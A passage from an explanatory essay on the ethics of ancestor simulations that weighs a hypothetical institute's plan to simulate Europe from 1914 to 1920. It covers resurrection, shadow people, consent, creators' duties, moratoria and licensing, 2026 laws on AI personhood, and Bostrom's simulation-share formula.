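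Pruss thinks that compensation can contribute to a justification. In his example, somebody wins a gold medal by not stopping a dog from biting Pruss. The medal alone does not justify this, but the medal together with a firm intention to compensate Pruss can. Pruss is terrified of dogs, but he would consider a bite worthwhile if it did no permanent damage and the winner paid off the rest of his mortgage. However, the winner only fails to stop the dog, while the simulator creates the shell. Pruss has also said what compensation he would accept, but nobody has asked the private what he would accept.

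Hick argues in *Evil and the Infinite Future Good* that an infinite good would make any finite suffering on the way to it worthwhile. This doesn't cover a future of three hundred years, which is finite, and perhaps no computer could run forever. The argument would also excuse far too much, since an endless future would justify two thousand years of agony as readily as two days.

The private's later approval could not settle the matter either. After three centuries he would probably be glad that the simulator had re-created him, but Turchin's afterlife includes gradual upgrades to people's minds, and the simulator could not rely much on his gratitude after altering his mind.

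Turchin's proposals for people who do not want to come back are also troubling. He would replace some of them with shadow people, but he would divide a suicidal person into a part that wants to live and a part that does not, and switch off the second. He also suggests overruling people who refuse because they fear a hostile AI, since if they refuse, only hostile AIs are likely to re-create them. A right to refuse gives little protection if the simulator can overrule it whenever it disagrees with the reason. The private may have hoped for heaven, and Turchin admits that living the same life again is not what most people expect from immortality.

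According to MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks that we may generally harm someone without consent to save them from a greater harm, but not merely to give them a benefit. A rescuer may break a drowning man's arm to pull him out. But a rich man who gives away gold bricks by dropping them from a balloon owes damages to the person whose arm he breaks, even if that person keeps the gold. The handout notes that the balloonist also risks killing someone, which may explain part of our reaction, whereas the simulator would actually kill people.

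If the man who wakes is the same person as the private, the simulator has saved him from death, like the rescuer who saves the drowning man. If he is somebody new, he was in no danger before the simulator created him, so the three hundred years are a benefit, like the gold brick, rather than a rescue. The table applies this distinction to his two years of war but not to his death, which he never needs to relive.

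| Is he the man who died? | Did recovering or matching him require reliving the war? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Defensible as a rescue, unless he would have refused |
| Yes | No | Bring him back with his memories, but do not make him relive the war |
| No | Yes | Wrong on Shiffrin's view, and the simulator owes him the good years as damages |
| No | No | Wrong to make him relive the war, and better to leave out the memories too |

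With so little evidence about the private, the simulator would almost certainly be in one of the last two rows. The first two rows are more plausible for someone who died recently and left a detailed brain scan, but a good enough scan would also make simulating that person's life unnecessary.

Resurrection gives even less reason to re-create the deaths of infants. A baby who died of whooping cough at five weeks left no letters and had hardly any memories to recover. A simulator with the baby's DNA could use it to start a new life without re-creating the illness.

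## Reducing the suffering by design, and duties while a simulation runs

The institute wants to learn from the war and the influenza, so it cannot leave out illness and violence as freely as a simulator who only wants to bring back the dead. But it could build its Europe in ways that hurt fewer people, and a reviewer who would refuse the full version might approve one of these alternatives.

### Simulating fewer minds

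The least intrusive change is to leave out individual minds. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a toy model of people who move house according to a simple rule. Saad cites its surprising result, that even a slight preference for neighbours of one's own kind turns a mixed population into a segregated one. Each of Schelling's residents is just a position and a rule, so a Europe made of such parts would contain no suffering. The weakness of such a model is that its results follow from rules the designers chose. If they assume that alliances draw countries into war, the model will produce a world war, and the institute will learn only what its own assumption implies.

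The institute could instead use shadow people wherever the suffering is worst. Infants are the best candidates because they account for 12 million of the 23 million deaths counted earlier for a run that includes the war, and because a program can imitate a newborn much more easily than an adult. If every child born during the run were a shadow, the oldest would be almost seven when the run ended, so a historian of the July crisis would lose nothing, though the parents' grief would still be real.

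Shadow soldiers are harder to make. An infantryman writes home and goes on leave, where he has to convince a wife who has known him for ten years. Bostrom doubts that a figure without experiences could pass such a test, and notes that it is unclear how much less computing power shadow people would need than real ones. These doubts are connected, because a shadow that needs a thousandth of a brain's computing power must leave out most of what a brain does. A soldier who needs nearly as much computing power as a brain to convince his wife may be doing what a brain does, including feeling pain. The reviewer could therefore ask how much computing power each shadow person uses, although this is only rough evidence.

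In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) advise against creating AIs whose moral status is unclear, which would include a shadow soldier who could fool his wife. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) also recommend caution when theories of consciousness lead to very different ethical conclusions, as they do when they disagree about whether this soldier can feel his stomach wound.

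A shadow that really is not conscious can also do harm. In an example from the 2015 paper, a cute robot and a stranger fall overboard, and a passenger who believes the robot's cries for help saves it while the stranger drowns. In the same way, a conscious stretcher-bearer might die fetching a shadow from between the trenches. To prevent this, the institute would have to make everyone at the front a shadow, including the doctors and chaplains.

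A more selective simulation would give full minds to only a few people. For the July crisis, the institute could choose the 300 most important decision-makers and simulate the 37 days from the assassination to Britain's declaration of war on 4 August. Each run would then contain about 30 years of conscious life instead of 3.15 billion, and none of it would be spent in the trenches. The crowds, newspapers and parliaments that put pressure on these men would behave as the institute assumed they would, so the findings would be less reliable. The design would be most likely to fail with the statesmen's wives, secretaries and old rivals. They would have to be the most convincing shadows, so they would be the most likely to feel something.

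### Changing what people remember or feel

Bostrom suggests that simulators could skip parts of a simulated life and supply false memories of what the person would typically have experienced. He uses this idea to propose what he calls a farfetched solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions. But a person can take this solution seriously only when they are not suffering, because someone with a toothache knows that at least that pain is real.

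The same point limits what the institute could skip. It could leave out an hour's bombardment and give a soldier a false memory of it. But if he lost a leg in the bombardment, he would be in pain for months afterward, and the false memory could replace only pain that was supposed to be over. The institute might have to skip most of 1916 to spare him entirely.

Skipping also requires the institute to work out the right memories without simulating the experience, which Turchin concedes may be impossible. If five hundred men were under the same bombardment and talk about it later, the institute needs five hundred memories that agree. It would learn nothing about how men behave under fire, only about what they do afterwards. Even those findings would be doubtful for the 1917 mutinies, because the institute would have written the memories that made the men mutiny.

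An institute that found it too difficult to skip the bombardment might simulate it and then erase its effects on the soldiers. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* includes a case in which someone tortures a man and then restores his mind and body to their earlier state, but the man was still in agony. Similarly, if a patient wakes during surgery, a drug that removes the memory doesn't undo the pain. The soldiers could not tell a skipped hour from an erased one, so the reviewer should ask what the computer calculated.

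The institute could also dull pain instead of removing it, much as some patients on morphine still feel pain but are not much bothered by it. For painful experiments on animals, Saad goes further and suggests replacing the animals with simulated counterparts that have only positive experiences. Dulling pain would change how the sick behave, just as it would change how soldiers fight. Fever and aching limbs sent people to bed in 1918. If the simulated patients hardly noticed their symptoms, they would go to work and infect others, and the epidemic would be worse than the real one. The institute could add a rule that anyone with a fever stays in bed, but then it would be assuming behavior it had hoped to observe. Dulling bodily pain would also not relieve the grief of the bereaved.

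An institute that could adjust pain would also be more responsible for the pain it left in, because someone would have to decide to keep the pain of a shrapnel wound, for example, at full strength. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that people who can set an AI's basic level of happiness have substantial direct responsibility for its joy and suffering.

### Volunteers who forget who they are

The most intrusive design would put people from outside into the simulation. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) imagines brain implants that control everything a person experiences and temporarily override real memories with false ones, so that somebody might believe they were an experienced pilot. In his later paper on natural evil, a twenty-second-century child learns history by spending a few hours as an ordinary person of our time. The child remembers nothing of their real life during the lesson,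 but remembers the lesson vividly afterwards. Dainton sees no obvious harm in such simulations if people enter them voluntarily.

Volunteers can consent beforehand, and a volunteer who "dies" on the Somme wakes up in a laboratory. But there would be far too few volunteers for the institute's Europe. One run contains about 1.15 trillion days of life, so eight billion people volunteering for a day each would fill 0.7% of it. The 37-day version would need only 300 volunteers.

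The volunteers' consent would be less convincing the more accurate the experiment was. If the institute changed only a volunteer's memories, the volunteer's own temperament would affect the result, and the simulated Kaiser might be more patient than the real one. Dainton also imagines replacing someone's whole psychology with a copy of Napoleon's. That would make the decisions more authentic, but the person who suffered would have little in common with the person who consented.

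A volunteer who has forgotten volunteering cannot ask to leave either. The institute could let each volunteer choose a limit in advance and have an outside monitor remove anyone whose distress exceeded it, but volunteers would still have to trust the institute. Slate's *The Future of the Past* (2010) describes how the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus considered having patients agree to be deceived about their own memories and then forget that they had agreed. A doctor with permission to change a patient's eating habits might also change the patient's prejudices, and the patient would never know. Similarly, someone who had agreed to spend a week on the Western Front might be unable to discover that they had spent a month there.

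The institute might be tempted to create simulated people who want to take part. In their 2020 chapter, Schwitzgebel and Garza say they are especially concerned about AI designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. Such a being's agreement would only show that the institute had built it as intended.

Three of the institute's questions fare very differently under these designs:

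| Design | Why did war break out in 1914? | How did influenza spread in 1918? | Could the mutinies of 1917 have ended the war early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual minds | No, too much depended on particular people | Yes | Only as a guess |
| Shadow infants and soldiers | Yes | Yes | Only if the shadows mutiny as real men would |
| A few hundred full minds | Yes, with assumptions about public pressure | Yes, but the full minds add nothing | No |
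| Skipped episodes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since the institute writes the memories |
| Dulled pain | Probably | Only with added rules about who stays in bed | No |
| Volunteers | Yes, if their own characters don't show | No, too few people | Perhaps for a single regiment |

Only the question about the mutinies still gives the institute a reason to fill trenches with conscious soldiers.

### The Simming Problem

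If the institute creates conscious people, it also has to decide what happens to them once the research is finished. In Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), advanced civilizations routinely run simulations to predict the consequences of major decisions. Most forecasts need only good equations for how a crowd or a government will react. A few need simulated individuals, who must hope and suffer as the originals do in order to react as they would. Most people in the novel conclude that these individuals have the same rights as anyone else, including the right to life, so switching off a finished simulation is genocide. Banks calls this the Simming Problem.

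*Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) compares these simulations to agent-based models, in which social scientists such as Schelling let many simple individuals interact. The more accurate the simulated individuals become, the harder it is to find a moral difference between them and real people. Nobody in the novel has a comfortable solution. A few civilizations delete whole worlds without regret. Others think an instant, unannounced end harms nobody. Most either avoid creating such people or intend from the start to keep them running indefinitely. Nexon notes that one of the novel's artificial minds appeals to the importance of even the least significant simulated life, but later aborts the simulation it was discussing.

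About 450 million people would be alive in each of the institute's runs in December 1920, so ending a run then would kill about twenty times as many people as the war, the influenza and infant mortality together.

The institute could promise that ending the simulation would be painless. *Can Death Harm Non-Persons?* (2009) sets out a view on which death harms a being only by thwarting its desires about the future. On this view, a painless end might not harm newborn babies or horses, but it would harm a couple planning a spring wedding. In *Reality+*, Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill even an unfeeling Vulcan that did not care whether it went on living. Both views count against killing the adults, though they disagree about some of the other inhabitants.

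### What creators owe

The institute might reply that these people owe it their existence and would otherwise not have had their seven years. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a conscious robot that costs $10 a month to maintain, whose owner decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. The owner says the robot should be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who painlessly kill their healthy son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. He had eight happy years, and they would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this as an excuse. Unlike Ana and Vijay, the institute set the date in advance, but parents who had planned from the start to kill their son at nine would be even worse.

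Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creators owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for their creations' existence and characteristics. The relationship may resemble that of parent and child, or of a god and its creatures. Someone with a god's powers over a simulated world also has a god's obligations, probably including a duty to prevent needless suffering. People who buy or adopt such beings take on similar obligations, so the institute could not escape its duties by selling the computer. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also compare creators of artificial life to parents or pet owners in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (2024).

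MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) is sceptical. It attributes parents' special care for their children to a deep, hormonal impulse rather than philosophical principles, and suggests that people who want robots to receive such care should give them expressive faces and only four limbs. This may be right about psychology, but a father who feels no such impulse still has a duty to feed his son. It is also a reason to worry that the institute's staff might see the simulated people of 1914 only as rows of data.

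### Stopping, pausing, saving and moving

The computing power needed to keep the inhabitants alive would be a poor excuse for killing them. By Bostrom's figures, his planet-sized computer could simulate 450 million people for another seventy years in at most a ten-millionth of a second, and could do so for all thousand runs in at most a ten-thousandth. A larger problem is that a faithful simulation of Europe, if continued after 1920, might produce another great war within twenty years. The institute can hardly meet its duty to keep the world running by letting this happen, so it would have to improve on history instead of reproducing it.

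Pausing a simulation harms nobody inside, provided that it resumes. The inhabitants would not notice even a century-long pause. If the simulation never resumed, the pause would be a termination, even if nobody acknowledged it as one.

Saving the inhabitants' state to a file and shutting down the program has the same advantage, but only as long as someone keeps the file and intends to use it. If the institute encrypted the file and lost the key, the people in it would be as dead as if it had deleted them. A file that anyone could open would also be dangerous, because a thief could run the people in it repeatedly, under any conditions. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* also describes a hypothetical case of this, in which a scanned brain is in a simulation of torture that repeats every ten seconds.

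Ending a run may be less bad if a nearly identical one continues. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five virtually identical ones, one of which dies ten minutes later. They think this seems less tragic than the death of a being that never split, though they are unsure how to judge such cases. The institute could apply this idea by starting a thousand variants from the same moment on 28 June 1914, ending 999 of them on 4 August and continuing the last. Each person in the 999 would lose at most 37 days of separate life, while someone almost identical lived on. That probably wouldn't console them, but ending the runs at that point is far better than ending a thousand histories that have been diverging for more than six years.

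The institute could also move the inhabitants to a better simulated world, if moving a mind preserves the person. It should not put the inhabitants of every run in the same world, because a thousand runs would produce up to a thousand versions of every adult, and a woman might meet hundreds of men who all remembered marrying her.

### Whether to stop a massacre

On 23 August 1914, German troops killed more than 600 civilians in the Belgian town of Dinant. Suppose the same massacre is about to happen in one of the institute's simulation runs, and the institute could jam the rifles. If it does nothing, the soldiers will be guilty of the killing, but the institute will also have shown what Schwitzgebel calls "callous disregard."

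Interfering would not spoil the experiment for the institute's main question, because by 23 August the war had already begun. The institute would have a stronger objection to interfering if it wanted to know how the war developed, since reports of atrocities in Belgium affected opinion in neutral countries. But it could rescue the victims without changing the history. Just before each shot, it could move the victim's mind to another world and leave behind a simulated body with no mind. The survivors would see exactly what they saw in 1914, and the soldiers would believe they had killed people. The bereaved would still grieve, so the institute would also have a duty to reunite them with the victims later. It could rescue everyone else about to die in the same way, which would mean finding a home for at least 23 million people from each run that included the war.

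A duty to stop massacres may well lead to a duty to stop murders, then accidents and diseases, until nothing of 1914 was left. This is another objection to such a duty, but the result is not absurd. It may mean that nobody with a god's powers should create a world like that of 1914 and leave it as it was. The institute would also not be disrespecting the inhabitants by limiting what they could do to one another. Governments prevent murders too, and few people think this disrespects the independence of murderers.

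### Whether to tell the inhabitants

Dainton argues that people in a shared, long-lasting simulation are less deceived than they seem. A woman who believes there is a table across the room is right in the sense that matters to her, since everyone else who looks will find it there too. She is wrong only about what it is ultimately made of. The people she talks to are also real in the sense that they have minds of their own. He accepts there is a case for calling someone in a solitary simulation deceived, because the other people there are only appearances.

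This makes shadow people harder to justify. In a simulated Europe where everyone has a full mind, a minister is wrong about physics, but his family is real. If the institute reduces suffering by giving full minds to only 300 people, his wife and children may be shadows without full minds, and he would surely want to know that. So the more shadows a simulation contains, the stronger its inhabitants' right to be told the truth.

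Even in a full simulation, people would be wrong about things that affect their plans. A farmer who plants an orchard in 1919 doesn't know that the institute intends to stop his world the following year. Telling him at once would frighten him and make the run useless as history. Psychologists face a milder version of this conflict when a study works only if the volunteers don't know its purpose. Ethics boards sometimes allow the deception if the researchers explain it afterwards. The institute could do the same if it abandoned its plan to end the run in December 1920. It could tell everyone the truth that month and let them choose whether to stay, move elsewhere or forget what they had heard.

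## Banning or restricting ancestor simulations

A conscientious institute might accept all these duties voluntarily, but a careless or cruel one would have to be forced. According to Bostrom, a ban works throughout a civilization only if its members agree that ancestor simulations are wrong and their society can stop anyone who disagrees. He adds that if almost no advanced civilization runs ancestor simulations, advanced societies contain hardly any fairly rich people who have ordinary human desires and are free to act on them.

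Bostrom had described such a society in a March 2001 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had written that our civilization seemed to be heading for either extermination or friendly AI, and that no one could simulate whole civilizations amorally in either case. Robert Bradbury, whose estimate for the planet-sized computer Bostrom later used, saw nothing to stop a superintelligent elite from doing as it liked with lesser minds. He also asked what harm there was if the deaths were only virtual.

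Bostrom replied that we may develop a "singleton", a stable world order in which one power has complete control. This need not be a dictatorship, since the power could answer to voters with competing interests. People might want a singleton because nothing else could prevent a technological disaster or a ruinous race for the resources of space, or a superintelligence might become one. None of these reasons concerns simulated people, so a civilization could acquire the power to ban ancestor simulations long before it cared about the people in them. Bostrom thought it much less certain that virtually every civilization would form a singleton that banned these simulations, but he called this a real possibility and the one we should hope for.

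He answered the question about harm by saying, "If you are injured, you know exactly where the harm is." He also accepted the uncomfortable consequence that the law would have to forbid some future beings certain thoughts, just as it forbids parents to mistreat a child, because those beings might imagine a person in such detail that the person came into existence.

In *Historical Simulations*, Jenkins (2006), then at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, predicted that a future society would very likely be able to overcome any ethical and legal obstacles to creating large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations. He concluded that we probably live in one. He also thought the simulators would probably end it once its inhabitants could widely build their own, around 2050 by his estimate, to avoid simulations within simulations. He lists the ethics of clinical research among his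 topics, and no ethics board today would approve a trial that ended with the death of every participant. A society can overcome a rule by satisfying it, changing it or ignoring it, but only satisfying it would give a reviewer a reason to approve a simulation.

### A moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes the strictest rule, a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk. Metzinger thinks it unethical to take an incalculable risk of this size. He would combine the ban with research into artificial suffering, and governments could lift the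 ban early or extend it depending on the results.

He suggests four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, and it must have a model of itself, so that it experiences pain as its own. It must have states that it wants to end, and it must be unable to experience those states as representations, so that the pain seems undeniably real. A designer could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these. A faithfully emulated infantryman would meet all four if he was conscious at all. An infantryman altered to experience his wound as a damage report might not suffer, but the institute would learn very little from him about the mutinies of 1917.

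Metzinger warns that the research he proposes to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. If the supposed error is to treat machines as things that could suffer, the disagreement is again about whether suffering requires living tissue or could also occur in silicon, and a government that is unsure who is right still faces the risk of artificial suffering.

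*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* also recommends delay, until people have resolved the ethical problems of creating such minds. It argues that useful brain emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. A legislature that waited until companies were selling emulated workers would face opposition from those companies.

### Rules for doubtful cases

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. In the working version, quoted in a report on MacSurfer, researchers treat an emulation like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, and a researcher who wanted to exceed those limits would have to show that it felt less than a real mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that a suffering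 human emulation is as bad as a suffering human. He adds that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom researchers would have to look after and might not be allowed to switch off.

The rule is practical because it uses existing laws. It also has their faults, so a simulated warhorse would get only the protection that a horse gets. It is unclear how the rule applies to shadow people, because their designers build them to convince others rather than to copy a brain.

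A posthuman ethics committee might treat us as our own committees treat mice. *We are the Earthworms! Aliens Using 3R on Humans* asked professionals in animal research to imagine aliens experimenting on humans under the "3R" rules, which limit the use and suffering of laboratory animals. Several responses concerned consent. One participant suggested that an experimenter can look for signs of dissent even without a common language, and another would work only with individuals who can agree. By the first standard, a simulated soldier who deserts has dissented from the part of the experiment that hurts him.

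A better tool for shadow people would be the test Yudkowsky describes in *Nonperson Predicates*, which returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may fail to clear any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. The test does not require a full theory of consciousness, because it only has to recognize some things that certainly lack it. Schelling's toy residents would presumably be cleared, as would a table of surrender rates. A test that always returned "don't know" would never clear a person either, but it would be useless, and Yudkowsky admits that he has nothing better than trivial tests.

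Bogdan Butnaru, commenting on the idea, adds that the test must not itself cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An inspector could not, for example, run a shadow soldier under fire for a day to see whether he suffered. The test also does not protect animals. Most people don't consider horses persons, so someone simulating 1914 could honestly pass it and still re-create the suffering of every horse at the front. A law about suffering would instead need a test that identifies things that certainly feel nothing.

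### Licences and legal standing

A licensing law could apply only to simulations that might create minds. It could exempt cosmologists, who, as Chalmers points out, already simulate galaxies without asking an ethics board. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest regulating the creation of digital minds so that any mind created will have an adequately good life. They suggest obligations for both the original developer and whoever starts a particular copy, so the institute could not blame the company that sold it the software.

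Bostrom and Shulman would forbid anyone to create suffering minds for entertainment. A contented digital actor could still play a dying soldier, unless the performance created an inner character who really suffered. They accept that some limited harms might be justified if it would be permissible to treat humans or animals the same way, but they expect fewer exceptions for digital minds, because it may be easier to design minds that serve the same purpose without suffering. They also doubt that consent is enough, since a designer can engineer it. They think we should try not to create minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

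Simulated people could not enforce a ban or restriction themselves. Somebody could imprison, copy or murder a digital mind inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest a service like those that protect children from abuse. It would work best if simulated people had legal standing, so that a guardian could bring a case in their name.

*“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* proposes a right that belongs instead to the person on whom a simulation is modeled. The right rests on that person's authority over their own life and does not require proof of harm. If it continued after death, the Kaiser's heirs might be able to keep him out of the institute's simulated Europe. But the right would do little for a private soldier whose mind the institute mostly invented, and it would forbid even a re-creation in which nobody felt anything.

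### The law in 2026

No law anywhere appears to protect simulated minds. Since 2022, lawmakers in twelve American states have instead introduced bills that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such bills. The main motives are religious belief, child safety and the wish to keep humans accountable for harm that AI systems cause.

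According to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, the Idaho and Utah laws prevent government bodies from recognizing an AI as a legal person. Tennessee's law excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports votes of 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor told a newspaper that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

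The Regulatory Review objects that these laws settle the question permanently while research continues. A later legislature could repeal them, but a population that cannot vote or sue would depend on others to seek the repeal. Whether the laws would cover a brain emulation depends on how each defines AI. Even where they do, a state could still punish cruelty to simulated people, just as it is a crime to torture a dog even though dogs are not legal persons.

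Companies can also make their own rules. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that from 12 November Anthropic would forbid sustained and needless cruelty towards its AI models, though only in extreme cases and not in research.

### Where a ban would leak

Small simulations would be very hard to find. Suppose somebody used Drexler's sugar-cube computer once a year to simulate a year in a village of a thousand people. By Bostrom's figures, an inspector who checked the machine at one random moment each year would have between a one in ten thousand and a one in ten chance of catching the simulation running. On the planet-sized computer, a full run of the institute's Europe would take less time than a blink. The law would therefore have to require permission beforehand and constant monitoring of the machines.

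Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with full access to a private computer. It would report whether a crime was taking place and then forget everything else, and anyone could read its source code to check how it worked. They concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. A reader of Elmore's *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience* objects that banning digital minds would mean controlling every computer everywhere, perhaps through a totalitarian world government. Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replies that we can ban things today without first solving problems that may never arise.

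The objection is strongest against a ban on village-sized simulations. A thousand sugar-cube computers would still need between four months and three centuries to run the institute's simulation of Europe once, so a government could prevent most re-creations of the Western Front by monitoring people who own a lot of hardware. But it would have to limit the total number of simulated lives as well as the size of each simulation, because a limit of a thousand people per simulation might lead people to run a million village-sized ones. Another reader warns that a pause on advanced AI might similarly lead people to use many more of the weaker systems, which could also suffer.

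Programs are also easier to move across borders than laboratories, and the institute would need only one country that allowed its simulation. Other governments could prosecute citizens who commissioned a simulation there, as many already prosecute people who travel abroad to abuse children. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs that rival states build to enforce an agreement between them. The less skilled side could design the bot and let the more skilled side inspect it, because the less skilled side might miss a flaw hidden in the other's design. Every country would still have to sign the agreement, which helps to explain why Saad puts the chance of a universally enforced ban at only about 5%.

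Simulators could not escape a single world authority's rules by moving abroad, but nobody could stop the authority itself from re-creating a war. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that competing institutions are more likely than one central monopoly to protect emulated minds. A mistreated mind could appeal to a rival institution, but its simulator could also move to one with looser rules, so competition would probably work best if all the institutions enforced a few common prohibitions.

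Some people who run simulations would break the rules without knowing it. Metzinger's ban covers indirect risks only when researchers take them knowingly. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* imagines a future in which governments respond to AI disasters by banning any system more advanced than the best one of 2030. Half a century later, a company starts to emulate human brains, which the ban permits because the emulations are no more advanced than that system. There is strong scientific evidence that perfect emulations would be conscious, but the public mostly ignores or denies it, and employees who worry about it quietly leave. If a state had passed a law declaring AI incapable of consciousness, such a company might even cite that law in its defence. Sandberg's rule would handle this case better, because the company would need evidence that its emulations felt less than people do and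 could not rely on sincere ignorance.

A ban would also have to deal with people already created illegally. If inspectors found a secret simulation of a village that had reached the middle of 1916, shutting it down would kill everyone in it. One of Elmore's readers lists other options, such as imprisoning the minds, freezing them or preventing them from multiplying, and notes that the minds are not to blame for existing. The best answer is probably to pause the village and then move its people somewhere decent. But this would give a man who broke the law to bring back his grandmother what he wanted, at public expense. The authorities could fine him and give custody of her to someone else, though she might prefer to live with him.

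A completely successful ban would also prevent good lives. One reader of Elmore's post fears that a long moratorium would make society averse to creating new life of any kind, even after the moratorium ended. Elmore answers that it is wrong to create a life of suffering but not wrong to leave a happy life uncreated. Someone who rejects that answer can still support a narrower law against re-creating severe suffering, which would allow simulations of the cafés of Vienna. A total ban might also increase suffering in some cases. Saad notes that simulated tests could expose their participants to less suffering than tests in the outside world, or make it possible to ask for consent, so a ban could move dangerous experiments back to people and animals outside simulations.

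### The 1914 to 1920 application under review

Under Metzinger's moratorium, the institute's application would fail immediately, because its historians could hardly deny knowing the risk. The institute could instead apply under a later licensing law that uses Sandberg's rule for minds of uncertain status, counts any shadow that fails a nonperson test as a person, and gives simulated people a guardian. A board might decide that application as follows.

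| Part of the application | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand runs of all Europe, 1914 to 1920 | Refuse | Rules for human subjects do not allow researchers to put people through a war without consent |
| The spread of influenza in 1918 | Approve without individual minds | An epidemic model can answer the question |
| The mutinies of 1917 | Refuse | The study needs conscious soldiers under fire |
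| An exact replay to check a result | Replace with a recording | A recording probably creates no new experience |
| The causes of the July crisis | Approve ten runs, with conditions | Few people would suffer severely, and the institute could care for them afterwards |
| The end of every run in December 1920 | Refuse | It would kill everyone still alive |

The July crisis would take up most of the meeting. The institute has cut this part of its plan to 300 full minds for 37 days, but a shadow of a minister's wife good enough to deceive him at breakfast would probably fail the test, so the board would count her as a person. If each of the 300 has ten people that close to him, a run contains 3,300 people and about 330 years of life, eleven times the institute's figure. The minister would benefit in one way, because his wife would also be there to hear the truth when the guardian tells him in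 August.

Ten runs would be a reasonable start. If war broke out in all ten, the institute could be 95% confident that the chance of peace was below 26%, and the board could then ask whether historians needed to know more than that. Before the first run, the institute would have to prepare a permanent home for all 33,000 people. The guardian could stop a run if anyone in it was in severe distress.

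Some board members would still vote against the simulation, because nobody in it has agreed to take part and a man who believes he governs an empire will learn that most of it was scenery. The institute could say that he gets decades of good life in return, but he did not ask for that exchange, and a good life would not need to begin with a deception. The board could avoid the dispute by telling the institute to try the short version first with volunteers, who can consent. If the figures around the volunteers passed the test, even Metzinger's moratorium would not forbid the trial.

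## What common ancestor simulations would imply about our own world

If a board refuses the institute's application, its decision binds only one civilization, but the chance that we are simulated depends on what every civilization does. Bostrom's formula gives the share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations, and that share can be large even if very few civilizations allow ancestor simulations.

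### The share of people who are simulated

Three quantities go into the formula:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that run ancestor simulations. A civilization counts even if only a few of its members want to run them and can afford it.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those civilizations runs.

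Take a thousand civilizations at our level, and suppose that the same number of people, H, live in each before it dies out or becomes posthuman. That makes 1,000 × H unsimulated people. If f_P is 0.1, a hundred of the civilizations become posthuman. If f_I is 0.01, one of the hundred runs ancestor simulations. If it runs a million of them, each with H people inside, there are 1,000,000 × H simulated people, or a thousand for every unsimulated one. Multiplying f_P, f_I and N_I gives the same thousand, and H cancels out. The simulated share is therefore:

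f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The 1 at the end stands for the unsimulated person. With f_P at 0.1 and N_I at a million, the share depends on how many posthuman civilizations run simulations:

| Posthuman civilizations that run them | Simulated people per unsimulated person | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

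In the top row, 999 out of 1,000 posthuman civilizations either ban simulations perfectly or don't want to run them, yet almost everybody is simulated. A ban that is slightly imperfect in every civilization has a similar effect. If each posthuman civilization would have run a million simulations, but its police stop all but ten, the simulated share is again 50%.

A million is also a low figure. On the computing estimates given earlier, one planet-sized computer could simulate a million complete human histories in fifteen seconds at most. If each permissive civilization used such a computer for a year, it could simulate about two trillion histories. The share would then fall to 50% only if no more than one posthuman civilization in 200 billion was permissive.

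In Bostrom's second alternative, that the fraction of civilizations running simulations is close to zero, "close to zero" must therefore mean something much stricter than in ordinary speech, where one in a thousand counts. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* objects that such vague words make the argument look more impressive than it is.

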